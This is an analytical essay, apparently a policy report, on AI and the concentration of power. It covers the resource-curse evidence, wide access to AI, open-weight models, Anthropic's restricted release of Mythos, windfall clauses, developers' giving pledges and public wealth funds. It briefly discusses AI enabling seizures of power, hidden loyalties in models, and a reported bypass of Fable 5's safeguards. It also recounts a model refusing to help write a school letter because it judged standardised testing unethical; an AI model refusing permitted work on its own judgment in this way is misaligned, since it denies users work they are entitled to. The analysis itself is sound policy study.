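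Political scientists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, to avoid confusing the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and many of their tests pointed to a benefit.

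Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil countries.

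The effect is modest in their main estimates. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, or by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they average together autocracies, which oil helps to preserve, and democracies, which it doesn't seem to affect. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* finds that fifteen years after oil production peaks, democracy scores are about nine percentage points above their earlier trend, mainly in countries where production peaked after 1980.

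Other researchers doubt that the resource curse is a general pattern. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the apparent curse to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe another view, that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. They suggest that the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier.

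The evidence from oil therefore gives reasonable support to the fear that AI income would help existing autocrats stay in power, but little support to the fear that it would turn established democracies into dictatorships. If AI does end democracy in those countries, it will do so by replacing people in government and the army, which oil never did.

In Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to protect autocrats only when governments took the profits from private companies in the 1970s. Most AI profits will go to private companies unless governments tax them or take ownership. Either step could reduce inequality, but in a country with weak courts and elections it could also free the rulers from depending on their citizens' taxes.

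### Reasons for doubt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and people to keep much of the work of directing and checking it. AI has improved quickly since they wrote, but Anthropic's figures on Claude suggest that people still use AI for much less than it can do.

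Slow adoption gives more protection against a gradual loss of influence than against a coup. If most offices need twenty years to automate, voters have several elections in which to object. But a president who wants to escape the army's control only has to wait for parts of the armed forces and police to adopt AI, not for hospitals and accountants. In a related criticism, Frazier argues that Amodei first defines "powerful AI" carefully but later blurs the difference between it and ordinary AI tools. The difference matters because none of the arguments that AI could help someone seize power applies to ordinary tools such as software that summarises emails.

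*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. The loss could itself interrupt AI's progress, because people who see their jobs disappearing can still oppose new data centres or vote against politicians who favour AI. Amodei already reports a public backlash. But opposition works only if people react before their votes and protests lose their force.

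Institutions may also be stronger than the argument implies. A US president who wanted to stay in power unlawfully would have to overcome most of the courts, Congress, fifty state governments and thousands of local election officials at about the same time. But these bodies are strong because the people inside them can refuse to cooperate, so the objection is convincing while people still do the work and becomes less convincing as AI takes over.

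Competition between developers is a more direct safeguard. If five companies offer similar models, a government can switch away from one that makes demands, and inspectors can use one company's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's. But competition does little to restrain a government that buys from all five, and it adds to the pressure to automate that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Competition could also end. Amodei fears that if each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader's advantage could keep growing.

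### Concentration and proliferation

Spreading powerful AI more widely could make power less concentrated, but it also increases the number of people who could use it to cause mass deaths. Amodei distinguishes the danger that individuals or small groups could use AI for destruction from the danger that governments or companies could use it to seize power. He acknowledges that some of the dangers are in tension with one another.

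To see why, consider a simple model in which several holders each have full control of a powerful AI system, including the ability to remove its safeguards. Each holder has a 2% chance per year of trying to seize power, and each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. Each holder also has a 0.1% chance per year of causing, deliberately or through carelessness, a catastrophe that nobody can stop.

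| Holders | Yearly chance of a seizure of power | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 63% |

With these invented numbers, the combined risk is lowest with seven holders. Making each holder ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe raises the safest number only to eleven, because a few rivals are enough to stop most seizures of power. But the model assumes the rivals act independently. If seven companies colluded, or one government controlled them all, they would be little better than a single holder.

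People who use AI through a company's service are not holders in this sense if they cannot remove the safeguards. OpenAI's case for wide access relies on this difference, because billions of people could use its models while the company kept control of them. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would permanently create new holders.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep AI in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few organisations. They would rather strengthen defences, so that an attack does less harm whoever carries it out. Strengthening defences is more promising against some dangers than others. Software companies can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but Amodei thinks attackers may have a strong advantage with biological weapons, and argues that defenders would need AI about as powerful as the attackers'.

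Safety rules can also concentrate power. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies. In the model, a rule that cut the number of holders from twenty to seven would lower the total risk, but a rule that left only one would raise it again. Requiring several independent people to approve the most dangerous uses could reduce both risks without adding holders, as long as nobody could replace those people for refusing.

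## Spreading power through wide access to AI

OpenAI and Meta both argue that the best protection against concentrated power is to let everyone use advanced AI. Cheap or free use can be worth a lot to people, even though it gives them no share of the profits and no vote on the AI's design. If a shopkeeper pays an accountant $600 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $20, the shopkeeper saves $580 a year by switching. The same system might help the shopkeeper contest a tax bill too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

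### The case for access

Altman wants OpenAI to make general AI available to as many people as possible, and to build enough data centres to make the compute behind it cheap. Altman and Pachocki say that people should be able to use AI as much as they need, and that everyone's "personal AGI" should serve whatever goals they choose. They think societies are freer and more resilient when many people hold power, and they expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing.

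Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison helps their case because families could benefit from electric light without owning the power company. But private companies were slow to serve the countryside, and in the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity. Many of the others got it after the federal government began lending to farmer-owned cooperatives. State regulators also limited what power companies could charge. Rural Americans therefore got electricity partly through public control and customer ownership, neither of which comes with a personal AGI.

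Meta's version is "personal superintelligence", which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out in a letter in July 2025. In a passage quoted in Product Geeks' *Meta is getting personal..again*, Zuckerberg accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer essay from August 2026, bases the case on a balance of power. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Meta promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more compute.

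The lawyer example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Suppose a tenant uses the free version against a landlord who buys 100 times as much compute. If extra compute stops helping once the system has found the relevant law, the two sides are equal and Zuckerberg is right. If every doubling of compute produces better arguments, the landlord is between six and seven doublings ahead. Zuckerberg says the auction will direct compute to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but a bid also depends on what the bidder can afford. A tenant about to lose a home may need the compute more than the landlord does but have only $50 to bid.

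Zuckerberg also imagines an agent that works for its user around the clock, which would be expensive with today's best models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $40 per million output tokens for a model sold only to approved organisations. At that price, an agent writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would cost about $173 a day, or $63,000 a year. However, prices are falling fast, which is good evidence for Altman's plan. The first Mythos model cost $125 per million output tokens in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Two more cuts of the same percentage would bring the yearly cost down to about $6,500, but most people in the world live on less than that.

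### Who uses AI now

People in rich countries use AI far more than people in poor ones. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with the amount expected from its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the expected amount and Canada's was 2.9 times, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that countries with 1% higher output per person had 0.7% higher use per working-age person. If that relationship holds at all income levels, a country with ten times another's output per person uses Claude about five times as much per working-age person, so Claude use is less unequal than income.

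In its next study, Anthropic (2026) analysed use of Claude in November 2025 and found that the gaps between countries persisted. The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the highest total use. Anthropic also found that use within the United States was evening out quickly enough for the states to be level in two to five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* notes that the study covered a million conversations from a single week and a million records from business customers' software. It also reports Anthropic's warning that richer countries' heavier and more varied use could widen global inequality.

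Anthropic collected and classified all of these data, and they cover only Claude, so a Nigerian student who uses ChatGPT or an open-weight model does not appear in them. The data also do not show whether people in poorer countries use Claude less because of its price, poor internet connections, language or the kind of work they do. Cheaper access would help only where price is the reason.

### Dependence on the provider

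A company can withdraw access to its models, and a government can force it to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days.

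The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including other companies', could find the same software flaws. This is the company's own defence, and the order may have been justified, but it still shows how little say users have. When the government lifted the restrictions, the US commerce secretary said it had been making sure that Fable was aligned with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Users in Brazil or Kenya might reasonably wonder whether their own interests were considered. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Data centres can serve customers abroad, but the host country's government can interrupt the service.

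A provider can also influence what people do with AI. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta proposes to align each agent with its user's goals instead of the company's, and to offer a private mode that hides the user's information from Meta. But PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg never mentions advertising, which pays for Meta's infrastructure. In one of Zuckerberg's examples, an agent orders the ingredients for a child's baking. Meta could make that agent favour shops that pay Meta, even in private mode.

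A tenant with a good AI lawyer has more power over the landlord, but not over the company that supplies the lawyer. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* therefore goes too far when it concludes that "access is not power". The Decoder notes a related gap in Altman's argument, which contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by people but leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore supply nearly everyone and still describe the result as decentralised.

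If three billion people relied on one company's personal AGI, they could resist a doubling of its price only if another company offered something about as good and they could take their records and their agent's memory with them. Wide access therefore protects people from the provider only if there is competition and a right to switch. Zuckerberg calls for several frontier developers whose models have different values. Altman expects that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of users' empowerment for resilience. Limiting access might be the right choice in an emergency, but users would have no vote on that decision.

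### Open-weight models as an alternative

Publishing a model's weights removes much of this dependence, and open-weight models can also be far cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved.

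Few people could run the best open models at home. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends two high-end Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. But several companies host the model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another and keep the same model. Most people would benefit from open weights through this choice of hosts.

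They would have to accept abilities that the best closed models had months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long ago closed models first reached the scores that open ones reach now. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity. A delay of a few months hardly matters to someone learning algebra, but it could decide a lawsuit or a share trade against an opponent with the newest model.

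Access to open weights also depends on companies continuing to publish them, and Meta has changed its mind more than once. It began releasing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023, but by July 2025 Zuckerberg was saying that Meta needed to be careful about what it chose to open (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In August 2026 Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Muse Spark Open came out in October under a licence that limits commercial use. By then Meta had already launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

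Meta now publishes good models but keeps its best ones closed. Nolan suggests that it returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models fell behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind gives up less by publishing, so Meta might publish less if it caught up. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its frontier models closed, and that Anthropic had released no open-weight models by August 2026.

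Some critics of Meta still support open models. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that shared access to them helps protect people when AI can be used to break into voting and benefits systems. Published weights also spread any dangerous abilities permanently. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, even an advocate of open models asked whether he had misjudged the danger, in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

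### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are a hard case for wide access because they are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that can help both defenders repairing their systems and attackers trying to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. It set aside up to $100 million in free usage.

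Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Everyone who uses Firefox benefited. But the partners could repair their own products first, and some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services. Competitors without access were at a disadvantage however good their staff were.

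Volunteers who maintain open-source software struggled to keep up with reports of flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The volunteers needed more time and help as well as better tools.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

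How long the advantage lasted depends on the comparison. The public waited about two months for Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards that block risky requests. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on one cybersecurity test, according to SC Media UK, though OpenAI also reserved its strongest defensive abilities for approved users. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot published that model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after the first partners got Mythos Preview.

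By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. Five months is a short lead, but organisations that get every new model early always have it. Their advantage has at least become narrower. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6%. The restricted version is better mainly in the parts of cybersecurity and biology where the safeguards intervene.

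Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Independent tests do show a large advance in the related skill of building attacks that exploit flaws. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. But the complaint about secrecy is fair. The website Tech Jack Solutions notes that Anthropic did not publish its criteria for choosing partners or describe a way to appeal. Anthropic later explained that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access.

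Choosing partners by the number of people they serve is sensible but leaves gaps. A 12-person firm that maintains software for rural hospitals, for example, would serve too few people to rank highly, and it might not be able to keep thieves from using its account. Anthropic could reasonably refuse it direct access, but the hospitals would still need protection. A fair scheme would let the firm use the model under supervision or pay a larger partner to check its software.

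Fair rules would also require Anthropic to publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons when it refuses. Someone with no stake in the company should hear appeals. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were launch partners and have all invested in Anthropic, so the company should disclose such ties when it announces who has access.

The rules should also say when a restriction ends. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, keeping the older one from honest users is harder to justify. A convenient service might still help attackers who cannot run a large open model themselves, but Anthropic should have to show this each time it extends the restriction.

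## Developers' pledges to give away profits

Even the fairest rules on access to AI would leave the profits with its developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give away some of their profits, but these promises are worth much less if the companies can withdraw them.

### The Windfall Clause

A firm that signs a windfall clause pledges to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. It owes little or nothing unless its yearly profits reach a large share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Firms sign before anyone knows which of them will earn that much. The payments go to a separate body, the distributor, which spends the money to benefit people around the world. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating profits of about 1% of world product as a windfall. The threshold is a share rather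 than a fixed sum because AI might make the whole economy much larger, and a trillion dollars would then be less remarkable.

Their example schedule works like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume a world product of $120 trillion, a round figure close to recent estimates.

| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world product | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
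|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of world product would make $2.4 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total is about $251 billion, or 10% of its profits.

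Nvidia has signed no such clause, but its profits are large enough to show how the lower brackets work. Its net income last quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), or about $261 billion over a year. That is 0.22% of world product, so Nvidia would owe 1% of the $141 billion above the first threshold, or $1.4 billion. Because the clause counts profit before tax, Nvidia would probably owe closer to $2 billion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only firm that earned enough to owe anything.

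The early payments were deliberately small. They would get the firm used to paying and give the distributor practice at spending, and a record of payments would make it harder for the firm to claim in court that it had never meant to be bound.

Because the brackets apply to each firm separately, the clause would raise far less from several highly profitable firms than from one. A single firm with $3 trillion in profits would owe about $371 billion, while three firms with $1 trillion each would owe a total of about $26 billion on the same combined profits. The schedule therefore suits a market in which one firm far outearns the others. If several developers remain competitive, the public would need lower thresholds or a tax to get a comparable share.

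### Would firms sign and then pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to sign pledges early because an unlikely payment in the distant future costs little today. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. In return, the firm might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less risk of a government seizing its assets.

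The cost rises quickly as success gets closer. With a 30% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost is about $510 billion, nearly 800 times the earlier estimate. A developer that believes its own forecasts of advanced AI would already find the clause expensive.

The legal argument has the same weakness. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets directors give to charity if the gift is reasonable and they believe it serves the company. In the only Delaware case about the size of a gift, the court approved a donation that the parties variously valued at 7% to 17% of a year's net income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than $5.3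 billion. This expected-cost argument works well for a start-up with a remote chance of a windfall, but less well for a firm whose directors expect one. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to give because of its stated purpose.

An American court would probably enforce a firm's signed pledge. Courts have long favoured charities that relied on a pledge. In a standard legal illustration, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate still owes the rest. The harder problem is that a firm earning 2% of world product could outspend any charity in court, or put pressure on lawmakers and judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would be useful in the case, though the distributor would then be relying on a model that its opponent had trained.

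They have better answers to the worry that a signer would move its profits elsewhere. The contract can count the profits of every subsidiary. Selling the AI business to a firm that had not signed would not avoid the clause either, because the sale price would also count as profit. If the business is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take $2 trillion of that, the shareholders would lose by accepting anything less than $3 trillion. Splitting the company is more likely to work. If shareholders received separate shares in three smaller companies, there would be no sale price to count, and in the $3 trillion example the yearly payment would fall by more than nine-tenths unless the contract bound the new companies too. Staff can also leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and their old employer's promise would not bind them.

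Signing could also make it harder for a firm to raise money. An investor who valued a firm only for its chance of earning 2% of the world's economic output would pay about 10% less for it if it had signed. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting signers pay in non-voting shares and sell new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits. That would make it easier to raise money, but each share with a prior claim would leave less for the distributor. They concede that if the clause unavoidably created bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

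### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI came closer to a windfall clause than any other leading developer. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. In October 2025 it reorganised and replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them.

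Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then, according to The Decoder. If that were the only outside money, a 100-fold cap would let investors keep the first $1.3 trillion of returns over the company's life, and a 20-fold cap the first $260 billion.

| Total returns to all owners | Nonprofit's part, 100-fold cap | Nonprofit's part, 20-fold cap | Nonprofit's part, 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
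| $200 billion | 0 | 0 | $52 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | 0 | $990 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8.7 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit's shares are worth far more than it would have received under the 100-fold cap, and the Foundation can sell some of them without waiting for investors to collect their full returns. Once returns pass about $1.76 trillion, the cap would have paid the nonprofit more, by a margin that grows quickly. Giving up the cap therefore helped the nonprofit if OpenAI has ordinary success but hurt it if profits are extreme, which is the case the cap was designed for. This comparison is simplified, because OpenAI had many investors with different caps. Taylor also reported that the Foundation would receive additional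 shares if the company reached a valuation milestone, which narrows the gap somewhat.

Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. This explanation is only partly convincing. If competition ruled out returns above the cap, investors would have had little reason to want it removed. Yet SoftBank had made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI conditional on the reorganisation. OpenAI's experience supports the idea that firms promise more readily while success is uncertain. It also suggests that they will try to renegotiate once success looks likely, so someone outside the firm needs the power to refuse changes to the promise.

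The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. It had started that year with about $14 million. During 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02% of its year-end holdings.

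The Foundation received its shares late that year, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Its grants have since increased. *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), which an AI system compiled from public information, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million. If that is right, the approved grants equal about 0.6% of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US requirement that most private foundations spend roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. Its largest commitment is to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and on protection against AI's risks.

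### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledges are worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price. The remaining 20% would leave them an average of about $4 billion each. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing with the US securities regulator describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, or to whom.

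Anthropic's founders would lose little power by giving away the shares they have pledged. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they vote together through a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder needs to keep only 2% of the shares they had at the stock-market listing to retain a say in that company. They could therefore make the pledge binding by transferring the shares to charities as soon as the listing rules allow, in November 2027 at the latest, and still control those votes.

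Staff giving is further along. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for every share donated by longer-serving staff, and one for every share donated by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add roughly $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

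In October 2026 the company also put 5% of its own shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. This resembles a windfall clause based on market value, which O'Keefe and colleagues considered especially promising. If Anthropic's value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion and the board added the full 2%, the fund would grow from $75 billion to about $158 billion, a gain equal to 11% of the increase in Anthropic's value. But the board does not have to add anything. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has set no timetable for spending the money.

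### Who chooses, and who can take it back

| Gift | Who chooses the recipients | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The distributor | Nobody acting alone, if courts enforce the contract |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The Foundation's directors | Nobody, since the Foundation already owns them |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Unclear until Anthropic publishes the fund's rules |
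| Staff shares in donor-advised funds | The employee, who advises the fund | Nobody, once the fund has the shares |
| Founders' pledges | Each founder | Each founder |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor cannot reclaim the money, but the fund has no deadline for paying it out, so an irrevocable gift may not reach anyone for years.

Even an irrevocable gift may leave people close to the company deciding how the money is spent. The OpenAI Foundation both makes grants and appoints OpenAI's board, and in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, campaigner Orson Aguilar asks whether it is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes with measurable results, such as global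 health and AI safety, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Voters who disagree with these priorities cannot replace the donors, although the causes may well do more good than those a legislature would have chosen.

The public also pays for part of these gifts. A founder in California who sold $100 of shares that had cost almost nothing could owe about $37 in federal and state tax. A founder who gives the shares to a charity instead owes no tax on the gain and decides where the whole $100 goes. The public loses less if the founder would never have sold the shares, but the gift still includes some money that elected governments could have spent.

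A donor who tries to do the most good per dollar may also give nothing to the people AI has harmed. Suppose a call-centre worker in Manila loses a job to AI and asks a windfall distributor for a year's wages. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research finding that malaria prevention does more good per dollar than cash grants, even grants to very poor people. A distributor that followed this evidence would turn the worker down and buy mosquito nets. That might be the best use of the money, but it would not compensate the worker, who would have a right to compensation only if a law or contract named displaced workers.

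Philanthropy has a clear advantage over national taxes because it can cross borders. If the United States taxed its AI companies, most of the money would go to Americans, and neither the worker in Manila nor a child at risk of malaria can vote there. But the pledges are too small to replace public support for Americans. The founders' $112 billion would come to a single payment of about $330 per US resident.

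O'Keefe and colleagues do not offer the clause as a substitute for taxation, and they admit that it shares profits without sharing control of AI. They suggest ways to give the public more say over the money, such as electing some of the people who spend it or letting beneficiaries challenge their decisions in court. They would also let an independent body release a firm from the clause if a fair and well-designed global tax replaced it. Under a poorly designed national tax, the firm would owe both the tax and its payments under the clause.

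## Public ownership of a share in AI companies

Giving away profits would still leave AI companies privately owned. Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman have all suggested that the American public should own part of them. They disagree about how much the public should own, whether the companies should have a choice, and who should vote the shares. Most plans involve a public wealth fund, though some would put shares into people's own accounts.

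### The Alaskan and Norwegian funds

The two best-known public wealth funds began with oil revenue. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue since 1976, and its fund now holds $91 billion, or about $123,000 per resident. Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that the fund helps pay for the state budget and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, about 1% of each resident's share of the fund.

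Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, according to Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government spends money from the fund through its ordinary budget rather than sending cheques to citizens. It aims to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at 3% a year. This comes to about $60 billion a year, or $10,700 per person, in public services and lower taxes.

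Neither fund runs the companies it invests in. A unit of Norway's central bank votes the Norwegian fund's shares, but the fund buys shares only abroad and may not own more than 10% of any listed company. A fund that held half of a few American AI companies would have far more control over them.

### OpenAI's proposals

In its April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a national fund that would invest in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the proposal in full and notes that OpenAI did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from. OpenAI left that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together, so it did not commit to contributing any money itself.

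Gardels recalls Altman's proposal to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares to a fund. If the fund kept every share, it would own 4.9% of each company after two years, 22% after ten, and half after about 27.

OpenAI's reported offer to the US government is much smaller. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, cites a Financial Times report from July that OpenAI executives had suggested handing over 5% of the company. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Other developers might give 5% too. Anthropic's 5% would have been worth $48.25 billion then and about $88 billion at the close of its first day of trading. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts that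 the government has begun opening for children.

The talks had been going on for more than a year but were still at an early stage in July. Fortune (2026) reports that a gift of shares would need no public spending, but the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold them unless it used a separate government-affiliated body. Trump first raised the idea of a national wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration had made little progress on one by the end of July 2026, according to Schena.

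The administration has been quicker to buy into individual companies. Schena counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions but provides no income. Government earnings from shareholdings have no assigned use, so a stake in OpenAI would not by itself pay the public a dividend.

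Trump told reporters in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). But Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders wants to take half of each company by law.

### The Sanders bill

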